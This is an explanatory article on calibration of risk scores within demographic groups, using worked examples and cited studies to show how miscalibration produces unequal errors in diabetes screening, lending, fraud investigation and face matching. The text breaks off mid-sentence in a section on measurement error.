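# Unequal Model Confidence Across Demographic Groups and the Errors It Causes in Medical, Benefits and Identity Decisions

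## What does it mean for a score to be calibrated within a group?

A model is calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. It can be calibrated over a whole population but not within particular groups. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) used survey data on about 18,000 American adults to build a model that estimates diabetes risk from age and body mass index. Among people the model gave a 1% risk, about 0.5% of White people and about 1.6% of Asian people had diabetes. Screening typically benefits patients whose risk is above 1.5%, so a clinic that relied on the model would screen neither group at this score, even though the Asian patients would typically benefit.

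### Scores, thresholds and mistakes

A *score* is the number a model assigns to a case, such as a predicted probability of illness or fraud, or a measure of how similar two faces are. *Confidence* is the probability the model assigns to its own answer. For a yes-or-no question, it is easy to convert one to the other. For example, a model that puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 30% answers "no disease" with 70% confidence.

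A *threshold* is the score at or above which someone acts, by ordering a test, opening an investigation or declaring that two photographs show the same person. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (Petersen, Ganz and colleagues, 2023) argues for judging the score separately from the decision, because estimating a risk is a statistical task, while choosing a threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from ovarian tumours. Surgeons who operate extensively whenever the probability of cancer reaches 10% accept up to nine needlessly extensive operations for each extensive operation that a patient needed.

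The mistakes themselves come down to four counts. Suppose a model scores 1,000 people and a clinic flags everyone at or above its threshold (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the outcome | 150 true positives | 50 false negatives | 200 |
| Does not have the outcome | 100 false positives | 700 true negatives | 800 |
| Total | 250 | 750 | 1,000 |

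The *base rate* is the share of people who truly have the outcome, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. *Precision* is the share of flagged people who have it (150 of 250, or 60%). The *false positive rate* is the share of people without the outcome whom the clinic flags (100 of 800, or 12.5%), and the *false negative rate* is the share of people with it whom the clinic misses (50 of 200, or 25%). Both error rates measure how often decisions are wrong among people with the same true outcome, while calibration concerns how often people with the same score have the outcome. When groups have different base rates, a score that is calibrated within each group tends to produce different error rates between them.

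All of these counts rest on a *label*, the recorded outcome that developers train the model on and check it against. The label may not be the outcome that matters. The diabetes survey recorded a blood test for everyone and whether a doctor had ever diagnosed them with diabetes. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues trained a model on the diagnoses alone and compared it with the fuller record, its risk estimates were too low for every group, most clearly for Black, Asian and Hispanic people. Such a model can be well calibrated to diagnoses but still misestimate the risk of having diabetes, and checking it against the diagnoses would not reveal the error.

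### The definition

Write S for the score and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if it occurs. A model is calibrated if, for every score s,

P(Y=1 | S=s) = s.

Of all the people with a score of 20%, in other words, 20% have the outcome. Group-wise calibration makes the same demand inside each group. With A for the group a person belongs to, it requires, for every score s and every group a,

P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a) = s.

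The idea comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared the stated chance of rain with how often it rained, and concluded that the forecaster should adjust the scale. In the 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service applied the idea to groups, calling a test biased if its predictions were consistently too high or too low for a subgroup (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018, *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*). The machine-learning debate became prominent in 2016 with a dispute over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. That year, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, stated "calibration within groups" as a formal condition.

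The case for calibration within groups is practical. If people from two groups have the same score but different risks, anyone who knows this has a reason to treat them differently, and a decision-maker can no longer rely on the score alone.

Some papers use a weaker definition. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) requires only that people with the same score have the outcome equally often in each group, whether or not that frequency equals the score. This makes sense for COMPAS, which sorts defendants into ten ranks, because a rank of 7 is not a probability that can be compared with an observed frequency. But when scores are probabilities, the weaker test can miss errors. If people with a score of 20% had the outcome 30% of the time in every group, the scores would pass despite understating the probability by 10 percentage points.

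### How errors cancel

Overall calibration does not guarantee calibration within groups, and the reason is simple arithmetic. The overall frequency at a given score is a weighted average of the group frequencies:

P(Y=1 | S=s) = Σₐ P(A=a | S=s) × P(Y=1 | S=s, A=a).

Calibration fixes the left-hand side. It leaves the group frequencies free to lie on either side of s as long as they average out.

Suppose 1,000 people have a score of 20%, half from group A and half from group B, and 50 people in A and 150 in B have the outcome. The overall rate is 20%, exactly as predicted. But the rate is 10% in A and 30% in B, so the score is ten percentage points too high for A and ten too low for B. The *calibration gap* is the difference between the groups in average predicted minus observed outcome, here 20 points. In the diabetes example, the gap is about 1.1 points at a score of 1%, which is about as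 large as the predicted risk itself.

Groups are rarely the same size, and when they differ, the error is larger for the smaller group. Suppose A has 900 of the 1,000 people and B has 100. If 162 people in A have the outcome (18%) and 38 in B do (38%), the total is again 200. The 20% score is now two points too high for the majority and 18 points too low for the minority. An analyst who looked only at the total, or only at the majority, would see little wrong.

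Real models behave this way too. In *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers*, Kelly and Smyth (2022) trained a neural network to detect cardiovascular disease, using 49,000 of 70,000 patient records, and then adjusted its scores with a standard method. Its expected calibration error, an average distance between confidence and accuracy, was 0.74%, which most people would call excellent. But the model was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and significantly overconfident for older ones. Kelly and Smyth also proved that a yes-or-no model can have an expected calibration error of exactly zero while its confidence is off by an average of 25 percentage points across the values of some other variable.

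Errors that cancel out within a group need not follow demographic lines. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (Modenesi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable error overall in synthetic records from a care-management algorithm, but predictions of illness were too low among the sickest patients and too high among the rest. Black patients were over-represented where the predictions were too low, so part of their disadvantage came from errors that affected everyone there. A gap between Black and White patients remained within that part of the data.

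### On average, in spread, and at every score

People use "calibrated" for conditions of different strength. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) lists them in order of strength. The weakest is calibration on average, which means that the mean predicted risk equals the overall rate of the outcome. A model can easily meet this condition with inaccurate scores. Suppose it gives half of a group a risk of 90% and the other half 10%, while the true rates are 75% and 25%. Predictions and outcomes both average 50%, but every score is off by 15 percentage points.

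The calibration slope picks up this kind of error. To get it, an analyst fits a line to the outcomes on the log-odds scale,

log-odds(Y=1) = α + β × log-odds(S),

and reads off β, which should be 1. In the example β is 0.5: odds of 9 to 1 in the prediction correspond to odds of only 3 to 1 in reality. A slope below 1 means that the scores are too extreme, too high for people at high risk and too low for people at low risk. A slope above 1 means that they are too timid and huddle around the base rate. One model for coronary artery disease, built on 5,677 patients from 18 centres in Europe and the United States, had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, and its risks there were also too high in general.

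Scores can have a correct average and a slope of 1 and still be wrong at some points on the scale. The two formulas above require the observed frequency to match the prediction at each score.

All three conditions can hold in one group and fail in another. If scores have a slope of 1 in group A and the example's slope of 0.5 in group B, the average score can still match the actual rate in both groups. But a score of 90% corresponds to an actual rate of 90% in A and 75% in B.

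An even stronger condition requires the prediction to be right for every possible combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues call this condition utopian. Similarly, the philosophy paper *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) points out that only a perfect predictor can be calibrated within all groups at once. For example, the people with a score of 20% who later fall ill are also a group, and their rate of illness is 100%. Calibration within groups therefore always refers to a chosen list of groups. The paper also rejects the common view that calibration within groups gives a score the same meaning for everyone.

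### Why ranking measures miss the problem

Developers most often summarise a model's performance with the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person with the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen person without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores.

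If all the scores in one group are halved, a sick patient at 40% and a healthy one at 30% move to 20% and 15%. The sick patient still ranks higher, and the order within every other pair is also unchanged, so the AUC within the group stays the same even though the predicted risks are half what they were. Any other rescaling that preserves the order also leaves this AUC unchanged. The AUC for both groups pooled can change, because pairs that span the groups may swap places, but it does not show which group's risks are too low.

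Van Calster and colleagues give an extreme example using a model for ovarian tumours with an AUC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 leaves the AUC unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk of cancer then falls below any sensible threshold for extensive surgery. The 2019 paper on calibration cites a less artificial case, in which two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk were tested on two million patients. At a risk threshold of 20%, the well-calibrated model (AUC 0.771) selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the other (AUC 0.776), which overestimated risk, selected 206.

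Ranking and calibration are independent, as Petersen and colleagues note. A model that gives everyone in a group that group's base rate is perfectly calibrated for the group but cannot rank its members. A model that gives 51% to everyone who has the outcome and 49% to everyone who does not ranks people perfectly, but its probabilities are badly wrong.

Equal AUCs across groups are desirable, but they do not show that a score of 20% means the same risk in each group. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) observe in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking* that fairness benchmarks for medical images have mostly compared groups by AUC. When they tested the leading models from a 2020 skin cancer competition, whose winner had an AUC of 0.949, the models often overestimated risk and had calibration problems on new data.

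### What separates this from prejudice

The gap in the diabetes model arises because the model never receives a patient's race or ethnicity. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues added race and ethnicity, the systematic errors went away. This differs from explicit prejudice, where a rule uses group membership against people, such as a lender's instruction to turn down applicants of a certain race. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) describes the same pattern as the diabetes model's in criminal justice. Women reoffend violently less often than men with similar records, so a score that ignores gender overstates women's risk. Wisconsin has turned to gender-specific tools for this reason.

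Data can still contain group differences when it leaves out the group itself. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit method for clinical risk models, attributes gaps between groups partly to health records, which reflect neighbourhood, prior care and access to doctors even when nobody enters race.

American law recognises both kinds of harm. The Constitution bars government agencies from acting with a discriminatory purpose, while employment and housing statutes also prohibit practices that hurt a protected group without justification, whatever the motive.

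A lender can discriminate deliberately with a score that is calibrated within every group. A bank that wants to avoid minority applicants can score everyone by neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that if residents of each neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their race, these scores are calibrated for every racial group. The bank still refuses creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods that score badly.

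### Face similarity is not yet a probability

The explanation so far assumes that the score is a probability, but face-matching software produces a similarity score instead. It turns each photograph into a long list of numbers and measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, usually as a cosine similarity. A similarity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance that the photographs show the same person. Someone has to convert the similarity into a probability, using pairs of photographs whose identities are known.

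One common conversion produces a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable this similarity is if the photographs show the same person than if they show two different people. Converting that ratio to a probability requires a base rate, the share of compared pairs that are true matches. With a likelihood ratio of 1,000, a match is 99.9% probable if half of all compared pairs are true matches, but only roughly 9% probable if about one pair in 10,000 is a true match.

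Group-wise calibration then applies to pairs of photographs. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) defines it as the requirement that, at a given similarity, the probability that two photographs show the same person should not depend on the group they come from. This is the weaker form of the definition, as with COMPAS, because a raw similarity score is not a probability that can be checked against observed frequencies. Current systems do not meet this requirement. When a standard method converted one widely used face model's similarity scores into probabilities using only the scores, the probabilities were too high for pairs of Asian faces and too low for pairs of White faces. *Demographic bias and likelihood-ratio calibration in forensic face comparison* (Geradts, 2026) found the same weakness in likelihood ratios, where a single conversion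 for everyone overstated the evidence for some groups and understated it for others.

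## How does a gap in calibration become a wrong decision?

A miscalibrated score harms people only if it changes how someone treats them. Whether that happens depends on where the threshold lies.

### Where the threshold comes from

Suppose a false positive costs C_FP, a false negative costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If a person has the outcome with probability p, acting is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Doing nothing is a mistake with probability p, at an expected cost of p × C_FN. Acting is at least as cheap when

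(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN,

which rearranges to

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If a missed case is four times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for acting is a probability of 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that it can therefore be rational to act as if something is true when it is probably false. For example, a bank may refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate, because approving a fraudulent payment would cost it far more than refusing a legitimate one.

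We can also use the formula in reverse, to find the balance of benefit and harm that a threshold implies. In 2013, American cardiology guidelines recommended statins, which lower cholesterol, for people whose ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease exceeds 7.5%. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* that this threshold makes sense if statins help a person who would otherwise fall ill about 12 times as much as they harm a person who would not.

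The p in the formula is the true probability, but the decision-maker only has the score. The score can be used in place of p if it is calibrated within each group. Otherwise, a single cut-off on the score corresponds to a different cut-off on the actual risk in each group, as Pfohl, Xu and colleagues (2022) show in *Net benefit, calibration, threshold selection, and training objectives for algorithmic fairness*.

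Using the formula with miscalibrated scores can lead to large losses. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) audited models that act automatically when their confidence is high enough and otherwise pass the case to a person. It counted a wrong action as ten times as bad as a review, which puts the threshold for acting at 90%. At that threshold, one poorly calibrated model had a loss of 0.99 per item. Rescaling its confidence, with no other change to the model, cut the loss to 0.79.

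### Two groups with the same risks

Groups A and B are invented and have 1,000 people each. In each group, 600 people have a 5% risk, 300 have a 25% risk and 100 have a 50% risk, so we expect 30 + 75 + 50 = 155 cases per group. The model's scores equal the true risk for A, but are 0.7 times the true risk for B (3.5%, 17.5% and 35%). We treat a missed case as four times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 20% for everyone.

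| | Group A (correct scores) | Group B (understated scores) |
|---|---|---|
| People flagged | 400 | 100 |
| Cases caught | 125 of 155 (81%) | 50 of 155 (32%) |
| Cases missed | 30 | 105 |
| False alarms | 275 of 845 (33%) | 50 of 845 (6%) |
| Precision | 31% | 50% |
| Total cost (one false alarm = 1) | 395 | 470 |

The whole difference comes from the 300 people with a 25% risk. The system flags them in group A, where they score 25%, but not in group B, where they score 17.5%. Since the groups have the same base rate (15.5%) and the same AUC (0.77), calibration alone causes the difference.

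A score of 20% in group B corresponds to a true risk of 28.6%, so people in B have to be at higher risk than people in A before anyone acts. A decision-maker would choose a 28.6% threshold if they considered a missed case only 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. In effect, missed cases in B count for less than missed cases in A, although nobody decided that they should.

The system flags only B's most obvious cases, so B has higher precision and a much lower false positive rate. These common statistics make B look like the better-served group.

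### Which errors change a decision

The largest errors in the example don't change any decisions. The 100 people in B with a 50% risk have scores that are 15 percentage points too low, but 35% is still above the threshold. The scores of the 600 people at low risk are also wrong, but they stay below the threshold. Only the 7.5-point error, which affects people in the middle of the risk range, moves any scores across it.

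Loi and Heitz (2021) make the same point with film recommendations in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*. Bob watches a film if the system's score puts his chance of enjoying it above 50%. However inaccurate the score is, he chooses wrongly only when it and his true chance fall on opposite sides of 50%. Mishra and colleagues prove a related result about net benefit, a measure that counts true positives and subtracts false positives weighted by their relative harm. Among rescaled versions of a score that keep its ranking, a version has the highest net benefit if and only if it is calibrated at the threshold.

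The cost of a wrong decision depends on how far the true risk is from the threshold. Jakaite and Schetinin (2026), in *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees*, use this to limit the damage that miscalibration can do. When the score and the true risk p lie on opposite sides of a threshold t, the expected loss per person is at most

(C_FP + C_FN) × |p − t|.

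For the 300 people in B, this is 5 × 0.05 = 0.25 each, or 75 in total, which is the difference between the two costs in the table.

The diabetes model from the previous section shows how this happens with real data. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5. The model estimates the patient's risk at 1.15%, below the 1.5% screening threshold, but the actual rate among similar patients is close to 2%. A 40-year-old White patient with an index of 20.5 is screened because the model estimates a 1.9% risk, although the actual rate is 1.3%. Overall, nearly 14% of Asian patients miss a screening that would be expected to benefit them, and about 9% of White patients get one that isn't worthwhile.

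These mistakes may matter little, according to Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*. They put the cost of a screening at $100 and the value of a detected case at 70 times that. On these figures, the Asian patient above loses about $40 in expected value by going unscreened, and the White patient loses about $9 by being screened. Most people lose nothing, because 84% of Asian people and 93% of White people get the same recommendation whether or not the model includes race and ethnicity. Including them was worth an average of nearly $8 per Asian person, $1.60 per White person and almost nothing per Black or Hispanic person. Coots and colleagues conclude that the clinical gain may not justify including race in a model if there are important reasons to leave it out, such as patients' trust.

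This argument is sound but incomplete, because a small net loss can hide large gains and losses for different people. In the worked example, failing to flag the 300 people in B has a net cost of 75, about a fifth of group A's total cost. It spares 225 people a false alarm but leaves 75 others, who have the outcome, without help. Coots and colleagues also assume that detecting diabetes is worth the same in every group, and they expect including race to have a larger benefit if that value differs between groups.

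An error that is harmless at one threshold can also cause harm at another. If the threshold in the example were 40%, the system would miss the 100 people in B with a 50% risk. At 4%, it would miss the 600 people with a 5% risk. The same mistake often harms some users of a score more than others, so *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) measures miscalibration as the most that anyone could lose by trusting the score, across all decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1.

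When the treatment threshold is low, a score that understates risk can do far more harm than one that overstates it. A 5% threshold means that failing to treat an ill person does 19 times as much harm as treating a healthy one. Rothblum and Yona (2022), in *Decision-Making under Miscalibration*, therefore recommend a more cautious threshold when the scores may be wrong. By their reasoning, a doctor who wants to limit the worst possible loss should treat a patient who scores 4%.

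Miscalibration can even make a model worse than using no model. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, gives two tests for this. Using the model beats treating nobody only if its precision is higher than the threshold, and beats treating everybody only if the outcome rate among unflagged people is lower than the threshold. In the worked example, the threshold is 20% and Group B passes both tests, with a precision of 50% and an outcome rate of 11.7% among unflagged people.

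Now suppose that a missed case does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, so the threshold is 10%, and that B's scores are only 0.3 times the true risk. The system again flags only the 100 people at highest risk, and the rate among the rest is still 11.7%, which is now above the threshold. Using the model does group B as much harm as 995 false alarms, compared with 845 if everyone were treated. People in B would be better off if the clinic ignored the model and treated everyone, even though the same model serves A well.

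### When there are only so many places

Many organisations set their threshold by capacity rather than by weighing the consequences of errors. A hospital with 100 places on a care programme, or a fraud team that can open 100 cases a month, may take the 100 people with the highest scores. The lowest score selected is then the threshold, even if nobody wrote it down.

Suppose there are 100 places for the 2,000 people in the worked example, enough for the top 5%. Each group has 100 people with a 50% risk, so correct scores would split the places about evenly. But B's highest score is 35%, so all 100 places go to A. (With a smoother spread of risks, B would lose only some of its places.) The same error at the top of the scale did no harm when the threshold was 20%. The programme still reaches about 50 people who have the outcome, the same number as with correct scores, so its overall results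 don't reveal the error.

Checking the ranking within each group does not reveal the problem either. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, propose comparing people across groups instead. Their measure, xAUC, is the probability that a person from one group who has the outcome ranks above a person from the other group who does not. In the worked example, this probability is 91% when the person with the outcome is from A and the person without it is from B, but only 63% when the groups are swapped.

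However, a gap in xAUC does not prove that scores are miscalibrated. Kallus and Zhou trained a model on the COMPAS data whose scores were well calibrated for both Black and White defendants. When a White defendant who did not reoffend was compared with a Black defendant who reoffended violently, the model ranked the White defendant as safer 81% of the time. With the races swapped, it ranked the Black defendant as safer only 60% of the time.

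Even when every score is calibrated, a group can also lose places because the model is worse at telling its members apart. Petersen and colleagues used national registry data on more than 400,000 people to predict depression. In groups where the model was worse at separating people with depression from people without it, scores tended to be less extreme, so fewer people reached the top of the list.

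Scarcity also makes each mistake more harmful. *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit* (2024) notes that limited capacity can push the threshold above the clinically best one. The decision then matters more to the people who just miss out. Coots and colleagues imagine a budget that covers diabetes screening for only the riskiest half of Americans, which raises the threshold from 1.5% to about 6%. On their figures, a person with a 6% risk loses an expected $320 by going unscreened, and the gain to racial minorities from including race and ethnicity in the model becomes about ten times as large. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) later extended the analysis to cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. It also concluded that models which include race may bring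 a more substantial benefit when doctors use them to ration care.

### Who is harmed depends on what a flag brings

In the cases so far, being flagged has mostly led to help. It can also lead to an investigation, where the same error has the opposite effect on the person. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) distinguishes decisions by which score the person would want. A patient deciding with a doctor whether to take a drug wants an accurate score. A patient waiting for an organ wants a high one, and a parent whom an agency is screening for child abuse wants a low one.

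| What a flag brings | If a group's scores are too low | If a group's scores are too high |
|---|---|---|
| Care for anyone who would benefit, such as a test or a drug | Members miss care that would help them | Members get care they do not need, with its costs and side effects |
| A scarce benefit, such as an organ or a place on a care programme | Members lose places to people with equal or lower risk | Members gain places at other people's expense |
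| Suspicion or coercion, such as a fraud investigation or involuntary commitment | Members escape scrutiny, and cases among them go undetected | More innocent members face scrutiny |

Suppose a benefits agency investigates anyone with a fraud score of at least 30%. With correct scores, it would investigate only the 100 people in each group with a 50% risk, and 50 of them would be innocent. If one group's scores are 1.3 times the true risk, the 300 people in that group with a 25% risk get a score of 32.5% and are investigated too. The number of innocent people under investigation in that group rises from 50 to 275. Similarity scores that are too high for one group have a comparable effect in face matching, because the system accepts more pairs of different people as the same person.

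Scores that are too low can also harm people outside the group. If a child-protection agency understates the risk in some families, it spares the parents an unwelcome visit but may leave a child in danger. If a fraud team always opens 100 cases, scores that are too low in one group lead it to investigate more people in other groups.

Loi and Heitz argue that a calibration gap does not always disadvantage one of the groups. They imagine a judge who labels prisoners high or low risk and refuses parole to those labelled high. The judge sets separate thresholds for men and women so that, among prisoners who would not reoffend, the same share of each sex is refused parole. The label "high risk" then corresponds to different rates of reoffending for men and women. But if the only harm that counts is keeping someone in prison needlessly, neither sex is worse off on average. The underlying scores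 are calibrated for both sexes and only the two-way label is not, so the example does not show that a group can safely rely on probabilities that are wrong.

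## Why are models better calibrated for some groups than for others?

Developers usually train a model to minimise its total error over everyone in the data. This pushes scores towards being right on average, but not necessarily within each group. A group's scores can be wrong because the model lacks information that matters for that group, the training data includes too few of its members, its base rate has changed, or its inputs are less accurate. Developers can also cause the problem by removing information about groups to make a model fairer. All of this can happen even if every recorded outcome is correct, so it is a separate problem from mislabelled outcomes.

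### Differences the model cannot see

Write X for the inputs a model receives, such as age and blood pressure. If the model does not receive the group A, the best score it can give a person with inputs x is an average over the groups:

P(Y=1 | X=x) = Σₐ P(A=a | X=x) × P(Y=1 | X=x, A=a).

If people with the same inputs have different risks in different groups, this average is too high for some groups and too low for others. The model is then miscalibrated for at least one group, unless errors at different inputs happen to cancel out among people with the same score. More data doesn't help, because the formula already describes a model with unlimited data.

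*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) found evidence of this error at a large American online platform that approves and prices personal loans automatically. The researchers had the repayment records of 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, along with every variable in the lender's risk model. The lender withheld its scores, so they trained a substitute model on the same variables, without race or gender, and tested it on loans left out of training. The substitute understated the default risk of Black borrowers and slightly overstated the risk of women. It was well calibrated for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, and for men.

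When the researchers added race and gender, the scores matched the default rates in every group. The AUC rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, so a developer comparing the two models by AUC would have seen almost no reason to prefer the second.

The lender's profits suggest that its real scores had the same fault. Loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7% a year, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. Loans to men returned 8.3% and loans to women 9.1%. The lender had aimed for relatively high returns from Black and male borrowers, so these shortfalls were unintentional. Among borrowers who paid the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women defaulted less often than men.

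The error made credit cheaper for Black borrowers than their risk warranted. If the model included race and gender, the approval rate for Black applicants would fall by about three percentage points and their average interest rate would rise by 0.8 percentage points. US law forbids lenders from using such a model.

The audit covers one lender and has repayment data only for the loans that lender made. The platform also had to infer race and gender from borrowers' names, which may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. Coots and colleagues cannot say what information the model lacks, but they suggest that people with similar finances may differ in how much help they can get from family and friends when money is short.

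### When adding the group helps

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, worked out when a model needs to know the group. They defined several ways in which groups can differ, simulated data for each, and compared models with and without the group as an input. The examples in this table are invented:

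| How the groups differ | Example | Is a model without the group calibrated in each group? | Does adding the group fix it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| They have different inputs, but the same inputs mean the same risk | One group is older, but people of the same age are equally likely to fall ill | Yes | Nothing to fix |
| The same inputs mean different risks | One group has more exposure to a pollutant that nobody recorded | No | Yes |
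| They have different base rates, but the illness looks the same | A disease is more common in one group, with identical symptoms | No | Yes |
| They have the same base rate, but the illness looks different | A disease causes chest pain in one group and tiredness in the other | No | Yes |

The problem in the third row arises because the same symptoms indicate a higher probability of illness in a group where the illness is more common. Suppose a symptom is four times as likely in ill people as in healthy people. In a group with a base rate of 10%, about 31% of people with the symptom are ill. In a group with a base rate of 20%, half of them are. A model given the symptom but not the group has to give people with the symptom the same score in both groups.

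Leaving out the group has little effect, however, when the other inputs reveal it, as when a column labelled "sex" is removed but the remaining columns still indicate sex. If nearly everyone with inputs x belongs to one group, the average in the formula above is almost exactly that group's own rate. In the simulations, leaving out the group made no difference to calibration in this case.

### Why the best possible model still performs unequally

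A model that is given each person's group and predicts the right probability for everyone can still make more mistakes in one group than in another. In the situations Pfohl and colleagues studied, even this ideal model was never guaranteed to perform equally well across groups.

Suppose a model correctly scores half of group A at 10% risk and the other half at 90%, while group B is split between 40% and 60%. Both groups have a base rate of 50%. With a threshold of 50%, decisions are right 90% of the time in A but only 60% of the time in B, and the AUCs are also 0.90 and 0.60. The gap arises because the inputs are less predictive in B. More predictive inputs might narrow it, but changing the model would not help because the scores are already correct given the current inputs.

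Pfohl and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish this kind of gap from a calibration problem. The analyst reweights the whole population so that its scores are distributed like one group's, then compares the model's performance on the two. If the difference disappears, the group's mix of risks explains it; if not, the same score corresponds to different outcome rates in the group and the population. Matching on the inputs instead of the scores tests whether a model that doesn't use group membership is missing a relevant difference between groups. But a badly fitted model can pass either test, so passing does not show that its scores are accurate.

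Adding demographic group as a predictor improved the simulated models' overall fit and net benefit, but it often lowered one error rate and raised the other. An analyst who tracked only the rate that rose might have concluded that the model had become worse.

### Too few examples

Including group membership as an input does not help much if the training data contain too few members of the group. A group with 2% of the records contributes roughly 2% of the total error, so fitting what is different about that group reduces the total only slightly. Many methods are also designed to pull estimates based on few cases towards the overall pattern.

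A simple version of this, known as shrinkage, estimates a group's rate as

w × (the group's observed rate) + (1 − w) × (the overall rate), with w = n / (n + k),

where n is the number of records from the group and k sets how strongly the method distrusts small samples. Suppose k is 200, the group's rate is 30% and the overall rate is 10%. With 1,800 records the estimate is 28%, but with 50 records it is only 14%. Shrinkage makes sense because it protects against random flukes, but its cost falls on small groups that really are different.

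Pfohl and colleagues found a possible case of this in American census data, which they used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. When the model did not use race and ethnicity, the same score corresponded to a different chance of earning that much for people in the category "Other" than for everyone else, though the miscalibration was minor. Adding race and ethnicity as an input did not fix this, but training a separate model for each group did. We would expect this if a shared model had pulled the group's scores towards the majority pattern, but Pfohl and colleagues offer the group's small size only as a potential explanation.

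A model can also be well calibrated for a small group. In the lending audit, Asian borrowers made up about 6% of the sample and Black borrowers about 10%, yet the scores that left out race were accurate for Asian borrowers and not for Black borrowers. Having little data on a group causes the most miscalibration when the group also differs from the majority.

### Base rates that change after training

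A model can be calibrated for every group when it is finished and become miscalibrated later. Suppose a disease becomes more common in one group, while ill and healthy people in that group look the same as before. If the group's base rate moves from π to π′, the correct score changes by a fixed amount on the log-odds scale:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log-odds(π′) − log-odds(π).

Doubling the base rate from 10% to 20% multiplies everyone's odds by 2.25. A person with a score of 20% now has a 36% risk, and a person with a score of 60% has a 77% risk. This changes only the calibration intercept. The slope is still 1, and the ranking within the group is still correct.

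Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, tested this by training models on data in which two groups had equal base rates, then evaluating them on data with increasingly different base rates. The calibration gap grew for every training method they tried, including ordinary training.

The paper gives two examples of real-world causes: a new contraceptive pill that affects women's health but not men's, and new diagnostic criteria that fit one group better. In practice, though, new criteria often bring in patients with milder or different symptoms. The patients diagnosed as ill then no longer resemble those diagnosed before, so the error isn't a simple shift.

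Developers can change the base rates in training data when they choose which cases to include. A fraud team might keep every known fraud but only a tenth of the honest claims, so that fraud makes up more of the data. The model's scores are then all too high. But if the team samples every group in the same way, people with the same score still have the same risk whatever their group, as Pfohl and colleagues show. If the sampling depends on group as well as outcome, people in different groups with the same score no longer have the same risk.

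### Inputs that are less accurate for some people

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in the blood from how much light passes through a finger. Skin pigment also absorbs light, and the devices tend to read too high on darker skin, which makes some patients look healthier than they are. If a model learned what the readings mean mostly from patients with lighter skin, its risk scores will be too low for patients with darker skin whose oxygen is dangerously low.

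The problem has been slow to change. Researchers first reported it nearly 40 years ago, according to a commentary summarised in Medical Brief's *Shortcomings of new FDA pulse oximetry guidelines*. In 2013, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended laboratory checks meant to make oximeters safe for people of every skin tone. The agency first warned about inaccurate readings in 2021, according to MedTech Dive.

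The FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a January draft, recommends new tests, partly because skin pigmentation can affect accuracy. The agency also asked manufacturers to evaluate oximeters it had already cleared. It expects some of these to meet the new criteria without significant changes, and plans to review their updated labels within 30 days. The draft is not yet in force, and the final version will not be binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finishing the guidance is a second-tier priority for the 2027 fiscal year.

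An oximeter's error distorts a model's scores more when the model relies more heavily on the reading. If the model uses oxygen levels to identify patients in danger, the error matters most for patients with low oxygen. The scores can then be accurate for most of the group but wrong for the patients who most need help.

Measurements can also be noisier for one group without being too high or too low on average. In a linear model, random error in an input weakens its relationship with the outcome by a factor of

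(variance of the true values) / (variance of the true values + variance of the error).

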